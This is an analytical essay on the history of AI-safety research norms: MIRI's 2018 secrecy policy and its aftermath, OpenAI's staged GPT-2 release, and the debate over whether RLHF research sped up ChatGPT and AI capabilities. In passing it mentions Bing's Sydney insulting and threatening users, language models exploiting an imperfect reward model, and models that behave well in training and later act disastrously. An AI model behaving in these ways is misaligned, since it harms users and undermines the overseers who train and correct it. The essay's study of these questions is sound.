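Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, even though probability theory can't itself classify a picture of a cat, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. A mathematician working on them centuries earlier couldn't have known they would have this use. MIRI might likewise publish a theory of how to aim an optimiser safely, and somebody else might use it years later to build a stronger optimiser that they couldn't aim at all.

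Soares didn't claim to know which comparison was right. He thought it was very hard to predict what other ideas an insight would lead to, and he saw this as a reason to delay publication, perhaps for a very long time. The argument is strong, but it would apply to nearly any deep theoretical work, and there's no obvious point at which a researcher could say that enough time had passed.

How much this matters depends on how soon AGI arrives. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, nobody would have had time to turn MIRI's theory into a new kind of AI. The theory would have been useful mainly if people could apply it directly to deep-learning systems, which would have been a reason to publish it. Many people at MIRI thought such short timelines were at least plausible, but they disagreed, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

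The startup Conjecture later wrote its own secrecy rules, and the *Conjecture internal infohazard policy* observes that it is easier to keep a secret for one month than for ten years. Keeping this sort of secret does more good if AGI is decades away than if it is close, but somebody would then have to keep it for decades, while employees leave and other researchers work on the same questions.

### An example with numbers

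As an invented example of the trade-off, suppose that publishing an insight has a 10 percent chance of speeding up capabilities by three months and a 40 percent chance of speeding up safety work by two months. The expected speed-up is 0.3 months for capabilities (0.1 × 3) and 0.8 months for safety (0.4 × 2).

That favours publishing unless a month of capabilities progress does much more harm than a month of safety progress does good. It may, because if AGI arrives a month earlier, every safety project in the world loses a month, whereas a new insight helps only the projects that can use it. Withholding is better if the harm is more than 2.7 times the good (0.8 ÷ 0.3), and a person could reasonably think it is.

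Now suppose somebody else would find and publish the same insight in one month anyway. MIRI can then speed things up by a month at most, so the expected gains fall to 0.1 months for capabilities and 0.4 for safety. The break-even point rises to 4, which favours publishing a little more, but the choice now hardly matters.

The result is also very sensitive to the 10 percent, which is the number that Soares said was so hard to estimate:

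| Invented assumption | Expected capabilities speed-up (months) | Expected safety speed-up (months) | Withholding wins if a capabilities month outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of speeding up capabilities | 0.3 | 0.8 | about 2.7 safety months |
| The same, but others find the insight in one month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 safety months |
| 1% chance instead of 10% | 0.03 | 0.8 | about 27 safety months |
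| 30% chance instead of 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 0.9 safety months |

Hardly anybody can tell a 1 percent chance that publishing a result will do harm from a 10 percent chance. Yet almost everyone should publish at 1 percent and withhold at 30 percent, so two careful people could use the same method and reach opposite conclusions.

MIRI could also have shared the insight with a few trusted research groups, an option that Soares explicitly kept open. Suppose this produced half the safety benefit, 0.4 months, and a tenth of the risk, 0.03 months. Limited sharing would then be better than publishing if one month of capabilities progress outweighed more than about 1.5 months of safety progress, and better than complete secrecy if it outweighed less than about 13. On these numbers, limited sharing is the best choice across a wide range of opinions about how to weigh the two, but it depends on finding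 people who can keep a secret and will do something useful with it.

The example leaves out the effect on MIRI's own productivity, which was most of Soares's case. That effect could easily outweigh everything in the table if secrecy let researchers work twice as fast, or if it cut them off from somebody who could have corrected them.

### The expected costs

MIRI anticipated the drawbacks of keeping its research private. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since trial collaborations are a good way to learn who works well together. He also thought researchers elsewhere would get useful ideas later or not at all. Visitors and remote scholars could offer less feedback because they couldn't see the work, and donors would have less information on which to base their decisions. Secrecy would also be a social and logistical nuisance for staff.

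He said these drawbacks were substantial. MIRI would try to make up for the harm to recruitment, and he wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, but MIRI would probably have to accept the other drawbacks in full.

Soares wasn't worried about outsiders because they didn't seem to be getting much from MIRI's papers. People looked at him strangely when he said he was excited about logical induction, and those who had read the papers often badly misunderstood the reasons for the research. Soares was more modest than the people Karnofsky had criticised in 2012. He said that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining themselves, but his solution was to explain less.

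He also thought that academic publishing suited the work poorly, because no AI venue would take a paper whose message was that we used to be confused about something and are now a little less so. Once somebody has cleared up a confusion, the answer usually sounds obvious, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. He thought his own papers, in which he had tried to meet academic expectations, had failed to convey what he had been confused about. The pressures that drew other researchers towards benchmarks gave MIRI another reason to stop writing for journals and conferences.

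The first reactions were fairly sympathetic. In the comments under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post about the announcement, Ben Pace called closed research a very bad strategy for outreach and building a field, but thought it made sense for an organisation that cared only about research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people who discuss how to prevent an attack may give an attacker ideas. He agreed that having to keep what one thinks separate from what one says is a real burden.

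Another reader, TurnTrout, was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI's impact and keep it open to correction, both close to MIRI's own concerns. He understood the reasons for MIRI's policy of keeping research private, but said it would be frustrating to spend his time duplicating insights MIRI already had.

Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had left out future researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they had any talent for it and to start thinking along the right lines. Hobson suggested that MIRI put its rough notes online once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers wouldn't need a polished paper. This would have saved most of the explanatory writing that Soares wanted to avoid, though someone at MIRI would still have had to decide what was safe.

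Duplicated work isn't always wasted. John Maxwell recalled a practice at NASA, where three teams independently write software to the same specification and the finished system follows the majority vote of the three programs. The teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Several alignment teams might also catch one another's errors, but only if they eventually compare results. This is therefore an argument for delaying publication, not for keeping results secret indefinitely.

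Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful, if only because it "generates data for the community about what the consequences are".

### What became of the closed research

The community didn't get much data on MIRI's progress. MIRI had published forecasts of its own progress, which were made and later scored by Scott Garrabrant, who led its older theoretical work. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported that published progress had fallen short of his forecasts in three of five areas and matched them in the other two. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected, and it warned readers not to take the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It then stopped making the forecasts because it couldn't predict what it would disclose.

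This weakened the norm of argument, because secrecy had led one of the community's central organisations to stop making checkable predictions. MIRI could have avoided this, for example by recording forecasts for its private research and asking a trusted outsider to score them.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have put donors off. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12 percent less than the year before, and the number of contributors fell by 16 percent to 637. But the fall is poor evidence that secrecy deterred donors, since MIRI announced its policy only in late November and a cryptocurrency boom had swollen donations in 2017. In 2020 MIRI received about $6.4 million, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. With a few large funders willing to trust it, MIRI had less need to show its work to everyone else.

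MIRI's main private project was an attempt to build new foundations for AI without gradient descent. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the ideas and others moved on to different experiments.

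Soares didn't know why the plan had failed. He wondered whether he and his colleagues had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard or whether the theory had been wrong. He also said that the work had gone too slowly for the time that might be left before AGI. He didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause. It would have been useful to know whether he thought secrecy had sped up the research substantially, as he had expected.

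After MIRI gave up the project, it still kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default. It published some of that research, including new mathematical models of agents, but warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee giving his personal opinion said that an ambitious research push had produced essentially nothing but had been "absolutely the right bet". He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have had different work in mind. Outsiders can't check his claim, because judging a bet requires knowing how promising it looked at the time.

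### Why outsiders can't judge the policy

If MIRI's private theory contained an error that an outside computer scientist would have quickly spotted, secrecy may have wasted a good part of three years of MIRI's work. If the theory was on the right track, and an AI company would have used it to build stronger systems sooner, secrecy gave the world more time, even though MIRI's own project failed. If the ideas were no use to anybody, secrecy did little harm at MIRI, but another group could still spend years on the same failed approach because nobody had told them about it.

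The December 2020 announcement is consistent with all of these. Even MIRI's staff, who knew the ideas, couldn't know what outsiders would have done with them.

Secrecy can also make it harder for an organisation to notice that it is going wrong. Two university physicists who disagree about a theory can ask other physicists. If two people at MIRI disagreed about the new foundations, the few colleagues who understood the question mostly worked for MIRI too, and the most senior of them, Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, had come up with the ideas. To their credit, they eventually abandoned the project and said so publicly, but we can't know whether outside criticism would have led them to abandon it in 2018.

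MIRI could have offered some evidence without revealing its ideas. It could have demonstrated a program that did something surprising, or asked a respected researcher to examine the work and report only whether it was promising. A demonstration wouldn't have suited research that was mostly conceptual, as Soares acknowledged, but an outside review might have worked.

In hindsight, publishing the research would probably have done less harm than MIRI feared. AI companies have made most of their progress since then with large neural networks and gradient descent, the approach that MIRI was trying to replace. That makes it less likely that publishing MIRI's ideas would have brought AGI much closer, though a company might have found some use for them. In 2018 Soares had considered the possibility that publishing would do little harm, but he decided not to rely on it, which was reasonable given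 how uncertain everybody was. After the project failed, MIRI gave little account of what it had tried, which is harder to defend.

### Jessica Taylor's account

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) gives the fullest public description of secrecy inside MIRI. Jessica Taylor, the former researcher whose recollections Wei Dai had cited, left in 2017, before Soares announced the policy, but by her account much of the secrecy was already in place. She also describes the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning and belonged to the same community.

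According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive in 2017, around the time its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone with a secret project had to admit it existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. When Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, people discouraged her on the grounds that a real conversation about this among rationalists would bring AGI closer.

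If this is right, the secrecy went well beyond the reasons Soares later gave. Closed research was partly attractive because colleagues could share an idea first and worry about publication afterwards. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the ideal as one organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside". Under the rule Taylor describes, researchers couldn't speak freely on the inside either. Perhaps the 2018 policy was partly meant to fix this, since Soares said MIRI had benefited from letting ideas circulate internally before the safety check. He didn't say whether MIRI had dropped the rule against asking.

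Taylor also believed secrecy had damaged her health. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, during which she thought she had destroyed parts of the world. She spent time in hospital and suffered from depression afterwards. She wrote that for more than a year people had encouraged her to take seriously the possibility that a blog post could destroy the world, and asked whether it was any surprise that she came to believe her own thoughts could do the same. She acknowledged that psychedelic drugs had played a part.

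Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, disputed Taylor's explanation in the comments. He attributed her illness and several others mainly to a social circle outside MIRI whose members distrusted the organisation and took a lot of psychedelic drugs, though he said he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that she had been taking psychedelics before she spoke much with the circle's central figure, and that at least two other former MIRI employees who had little to do with the circle had also experienced psychosis. She still thought MIRI's information policies had contributed to hers. With so many possible causes, a reader can't tell how much secrecy contributed to her illness, let alone how it affected the staff in general.

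Her best criticism, which doesn't depend on the cause of her illness, was that a researcher couldn't tell whether the secrecy was necessary without seeing the information it concealed. Staff therefore had to take their leaders' word for it. In one exchange she got the impression that MIRI already knew of a working design for AGI, and that she could come up with one herself if she thought about it. She called this ridiculous, but an employee who couldn't ask her colleagues what they were doing had no easy way to check.

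Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood or misrepresented some of their conversations. For example, she had described him as saying humanity must use a narrow AI to design nanotechnology and create an emulation of a human mind. He said this was his best concrete idea at the time, and that he had never had much confidence in it. He remembered regular miscommunications of this kind before she left. He didn't discuss the rule against asking in his own comment.

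Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose research MIRI funded, wrote the sharpest reply on secrecy. MIRI's 2020 update had picked out her work as among its most interesting public results, but she wasn't an employee and didn't know its secrets. Kosoy thought Taylor's comparison of MIRI with a more troubled organisation was unfair and that MIRI's leaders were probably acting in good faith. She accepted that some secrets might be justified, but found it "very extreme" to make researchers go through an executive on the grounds that even the existence of a project was too dangerous to mention. She thought MIRI was overconfident in its ability to stay on course without outside criticism.

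Other commenters were less shocked. Military and intelligence organisations routinely restrict information to those who need it, because even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip, and a slip does less damage if each person knows only a little. This is a fair reason to compartmentalise, but it doesn't quite justify the rule Taylor described. She thought researchers could have admitted to having a secret project without saying what it was, and a rival would have learned almost nothing from that. Intelligence agencies also usually compartmentalise to protect facts they already have, whereas MIRI was trying to find out something nobody knew, and its researchers needed one another's help.

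### Partial openness

Kosoy wanted MIRI to be open about its management and broad plans, but was willing to let it keep some technical work private. She argued that if MIRI's supporters had known about the internal rules, they could have helped it find a better balance.

Nick Bostrom had recommended something similar in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness would mostly do good in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He was more worried about its effect on a race to build advanced AI. If the competing groups can all see one another's methods, none will have much of a lead, and a group that stops for six months to make its system safer may lose to one that doesn't. This developed the argument about weapons in his earlier paper. But openness can also keep a small group from monopolising the benefits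 of AI, and Bostrom favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and examine its goals and plans.

Bostrom and MIRI mostly agreed in principle. The hard part was deciding what counts as safety work. If an insight is like interval arithmetic, a laboratory can publish it and keep the rest of its research private. MIRI feared that its own insights might be like probability theory, in which case a laboratory couldn't publish the safety part without also releasing something that others could use to build stronger AI. This is a good reason to withhold a particular result, but not to hide how an organisation makes decisions or what rules it sets for its staff.

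OpenAI, then a nonprofit, also promised partial openness. Its Charter, published in April 2018, said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", as Axios quoted it. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. So OpenAI intended to publish less about capabilities but keep publishing about safety, whereas MIRI was closing most of its safety research. When MIRI made its announcement that November, Clark said OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on the clause, and he thought the question of when to keep research private was worth debating. The Charter didn't specify who would decide when a concern was serious enough, and a company could later cite safety to justify keeping a secret that was also commercially valuable.

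OpenAI tested the idea in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word in a text). The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a paper describing the model and released a much smaller version, but held back the full one. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

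Many machine-learning researchers objected. Some said they couldn't check OpenAI's claims without the full model, and others suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two graduate students at Brown University had already released a model of about the same size, built with roughly $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI had kept models of that size from the public for about six months.

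GPT-2 was an easier case than MIRI's research. OpenAI was worried about misuse that people could recognise, not about extinction. It also withheld a finished product but published the method, so a competent team with enough computing power could make its own copy. That limited what the delay could achieve, but it also let outsiders eventually examine the model, and most concluded that the fears had been exaggerated. Even so, the lack of misuse in the first nine months is only weak evidence that OpenAI could safely have released everything in February, since for most of that time would-be misusers didn't have the full model.

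## Alignment research that became commercial technology, 2017–2023

While OpenAI was arguing with its critics over GPT-2, a team there that wanted to make AI safe was training language models to give answers people liked. By the end of 2022, their method had helped turn a program that continues text into ChatGPT, which reached a huge audience within weeks. The early community had hoped to advance safety faster than capabilities. Its members still disagree about whether this outcome was a colossal failure or was justified by real progress on safety.

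### Prosaic alignment

In 2015 nobody knew what a powerful AI would look like, so Paul Christiano proposed assuming it would resemble existing AI. He called an AGI "prosaic" if people built it without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, for example by making neural networks larger. Prosaic alignment is research on how to align such a system.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo explains that Christiano was arguing with two groups. One thought meaningful safety work was impossible without knowing more about what powerful AI would be like. The other, which included many people at MIRI, thought aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Either view could lead a safety researcher to try to build AGI, and Ngo thinks Christiano was looking for a way to avoid that.

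In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) describes the approach he had favoured since 2015, in which people judge how much they would like the results of an AI's actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected the simple version to have problems because consequences are hard to evaluate, and because a system might behave well in training and later do something disastrous before anyone could stop it.

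Christiano therefore wanted to give the human judges AI assistance. His proposal, iterated amplification, combines many AIs that have learned to imitate people into a more capable system, in the hope that the whole will be as safe as its parts. Yudkowsky objected that the difficulty was hidden in how the parts interact. Geoffrey Irving's proposal, debate, has AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. Both schemes require an AI that can learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

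### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

If a user asks an untuned language model for a soup recipe, it may respond with three more requests for recipes, because web pages contain such lists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it answer the question. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called the resulting models InstructGPT. The method has three steps:

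1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the language model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

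The reward model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one a person will prefer. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that the person will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a three-point lead gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

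The third step can go wrong because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If training pushes too hard for high scores, the language model drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. In an earlier paper on summarising text, its researchers had measured how hard they could push before the results got worse. Yudkowsky later said he had been happy to see people realise in advance that their method would break under load, and then measure how much load it took.

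### From the first experiments to ChatGPT

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using feedback generated by an algorithm, which would have been enough to show that a program could learn from a practical amount of feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. The first project taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments, and Christiano writes that it was surprisingly successful.

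He also tried the method on language models that year, but the prototype wasn't promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Irving built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over, and his team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some team members began to apply it to OpenAI's products, and their work became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

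Meanwhile, safety was also part of the reason given for making OpenAI's models larger. According to Ngo, Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that it would help alignment research. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving later recalled that his team struggled to make language models obey instructions, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

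John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning and co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, worked on WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers Schulman presenting this as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Another OpenAI researcher, commenting under Ngo's essay, recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good reason.

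The most striking result in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper was that people comparing answers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. But OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters, so the comparison partly measured how well the model had learned their tastes. The safety researcher Beth Barnes told Ngo that the result was probably overfitted for this reason. Ngo first wrote that her caveat didn't change his point much, but he conceded in the comments that it might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

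OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. UBS, a bank, estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Ngo calls its launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He doesn't remember whether or how the team justified the launch on safety grounds, but he expects its members thought somebody else would release something similar if they didn't.

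### DeepMind and Anthropic

The most likely "somebody else" was another group of people worried about AI safety. When Ngo arrived at DeepMind in 2018, the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents in virtual worlds. One team was building a huge game world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat each other as their intelligence evolved. DeepMind paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

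Irving changed that. He had seen OpenAI's unreleased models, and although he couldn't say so to his new colleagues, he urged them to take language seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper presented it as an improvement in alignment. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it was too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

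Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had meanwhile founded Anthropic. Its first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", described an assistant that would be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that earlier alignment research had been narrow or speculative because researchers had no general-purpose, highly capable AI to study. Now that they had one, they could "tackle alignment directly". Ngo finds this absurd, because Anthropic had no assistant that needed aligning and was inventing one so that it would have something to align. That assistant was the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial product.

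Ngo draws a harsher conclusion about motives. At the time, some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, since a model that imitates human text should behave more like a person. Yet safety researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. It's weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model of human text with a little reinforcement learning added may still be much safer than an agent that learned everything by trial and error. Christiano thought the differences in safety were probably small and that somebody should test them.

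### Christiano's defence and Habryka's objections

Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argues that researchers can hardly make progress on the harder problems until they have implemented the basic solutions. People can predict how RLHF will fail, but they learn more by building it and seeing what happens. He adds that debate and similar schemes use the same machinery, and that if safety researchers avoided everything that made AI more useful, they would have little engineering experience when they needed it.

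Christiano thought the downsides were small because RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so he expected them to contribute little to its total progress. He disliked delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he likened to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public would keep hating taxes.

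Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the remark about the bottom line. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was approximately the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. The only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up RLHF by then was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had earlier thought RLHF was unlikely to matter so much commercially, because otherwise people who cared about capabilities would already have been working on it.

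Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, released when the public hadn't yet noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that a model trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

All the evidence on how much difference RLHF made is imperfect. OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and used full RLHF for a later one, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A commenter who had run small Turing tests found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than the older model. But OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different text, so the difference between them can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

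A few weeks later Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users. The best guess of Gwern Branwen, a well-known writer on AI, was that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka called the product "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that no other method would have worked as well as RLHF. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney also repeated itself a lot, which earlier models trained without RLHF hadn't done, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

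Ngo argues against Christiano by pointing out that InstructGPT outperformed the much larger GPT-3. The strength of this evidence depends on which version of GPT-3 was tested, because an untuned GPT-3 merely continues text, and almost any model that answers questions would look better. Ngo reads a chart in the paper as showing that the larger model had already learned to imitate human answers, which would make the comparison more relevant. Rafailov and colleagues later found a way to train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, as *InstructionCP* (2024) explains. This supports Christiano's view that the specific technique was replaceable, although their method was not published until 2023 and still uses human preferences.

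Another of Habryka's readers made the suggestion that best fits all this. RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent terrible ones, and a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot cares a lot about those. If so, Christiano could be right about the quality of the answers and still have underestimated the commercial effect.

The two men also tried to put numbers on the harm. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total investment at $200–500 billion, which made it an increase of 2–5 percent. He then said he could probably accept it. Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment in AI, and therefore expected a larger effect on timing:

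| Who estimated | What caused the speed-up | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment that followed ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Both of them made clear that these are guesses. Habryka also worried that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI companies, would now race each other and make regulation harder. Those effects could matter more than a few weeks.

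A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, then Christiano's work was at best neutral. Christiano replied that when and how people do things matters, as it does in most science. But if inventing RLHF a few years early was valuable for safety, it also had a downside, because it made chatbots possible a few years early.

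The important question is therefore what safety researchers did with the extra years. Christiano admitted that he had expected more advanced schemes, such as debate, to start working with models of a certain size, and had misjudged that size by a factor of about 100. He thought the most compelling argument against his work was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work with small models. Ngo says more bluntly that RLHF was supposed to be a first step, and that the next step mostly never came.

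Christiano's record is mixed when judged by the early community's norm of withholding dangerous research. He didn't believe the work he published was dangerous, because he thought its effect would be small. He also gave estimates that others could dispute, and later added a footnote ranking himself among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10. But Ngo complains that Christiano didn't write up his reasons for working on RLHF at the time, when people could still have argued with them, and that the original post didn't mention ChatGPT.

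### The overhang argument

Christiano had another reason to think that speeding up AI did little harm. An overhang exists when people could build a much more capable system with resources already available, and the danger is that somebody suddenly does. A company that already spends $10 billion on training a model can't easily spend ten times as much the next year, but a company that spends $1 billion probably can. Christiano preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion. On this view, faster progress now uses up the easy gains and slows progress later, when the systems are more dangerous and safety researchers most need time to study them.

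The idea goes back at least to 2008, when it was a background consideration in Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would advance. Ngo charges that safety researchers later used it to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to work on. Those improving algorithms assumed that a shortage of chips would limit progress later, while those encouraging investment assumed that something else would. If safety researchers push for more of every input, no bottleneck remains. Ngo also points out that progress usually builds on earlier progress, so an early start tends to mean getting further.

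The shortage of chips was the most solid of the supposed limits, but ChatGPT's success attracted enough money to help remove it. Ngo notes that investment in AI accounted for 39 percent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Ngo in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would recreate the overhang. Ngo was shocked and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives.

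Some people at AI companies and in the wider safety community now expect a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software so fast that progress no longer needs more chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but he thinks that people who do can't defend the old argument for speeding up AI to reduce the hardware overhang. If AI can keep advancing through software alone, any work done for that reason brought the danger closer without providing any protection.

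The best reply in the comments is that Ngo has misunderstood the argument. The claim was that the last and most dangerous stretch takes longer if it begins when the world has fewer chips, even though work on capabilities makes AGI arrive sooner. This holds for a software-only singularity too, because AI systems doing research also need chips. The reply seems correct, but another commenter answered that the dangerous stretch now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in spending on hardware, so the attempt to use up the overhang had been about as badly timed as possible.

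Ngo argues that people whose stated aim was to advance safety over capabilities ended up doing nearly the opposite, using arguments flexible enough to justify almost anything. He attributes this partly to the money and prestige of AI companies, and says the prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI himself. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

Ngo retracted his essay's original claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size and did much to convince academics that AGI was plausible. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei was its senior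 author. He also learned from a reader that Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's paper on summarising text, which moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

The retraction matters because it concerned one of Ngo's clearest examples of a safety researcher who refused to hold anything back, but it doesn't affect the history of RLHF.

### Can anyone tell the two kinds of research apart?

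Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote one of the most substantial replies to Ngo. He conceded that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect, but said he would have made most of the choices Christiano made. He also said he ought to change what he works on if people like Christiano had made things worse, though he wasn't convinced that they had.

Marks doesn't think the distinction between alignment and capabilities "carves reality at its joints". Many of the most visible faults of AI products, such as ignoring what the user asked for, are alignment failures, so any real progress on alignment will make the products more valuable. He also defends starting with RLHF. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the model had improved because of the debate or just because of the human feedback.

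Marks then asked Ngo to count the benefits as well. Current AI systems could cause far more havoc than they do. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read and monitor. They are also useful for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as investigating why another AI misbehaved. Marks thinks things could have been much worse in all three respects, and that building AI from language models probably helped with each.

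Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected, but thought most of this was luck. He declined to weigh the benefits against the harms because he didn't believe anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. This is honest, but it leaves his case incomplete. Judging whether RLHF research was a mistake requires at least a rough estimate of the alternative, which Christiano and Habryka tried to make.

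Raemon, a LessWrong user, offered a way to judge safety work without settling the whole history. Companies have good reasons to fix faults that their customers notice. If safety researchers fix those faults early, companies reach the next stage sooner, and people have less time now to work on problems that are harder to see and that no company will pay to solve, with no extra time later to make up for it. One reply was that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not obvious enough to make the world stop and deal with it, so earlier warning may still help. Even so, Raemon's argument is a good reason for safety researchers to leave commercially useful problems to people who would solve them anyway.

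It helps less with basic science. Interpretability researchers try to find out how a neural network produces its answers, and Ngo himself praises Anthropic's early work on this. Part of that work described "induction heads", components that detect a repeating sequence and predict that it will continue as before. The designers of H3, an alternative to the architecture behind GPT-3, cited these findings. They found that earlier alternatives struggled with the same kind of task, and designed H3 to do it better. Soares had warned that a theory meant for safety might help somebody build stronger AI many years later. In this case it took about a year, although H3 didn't displace GPT-3's architecture.

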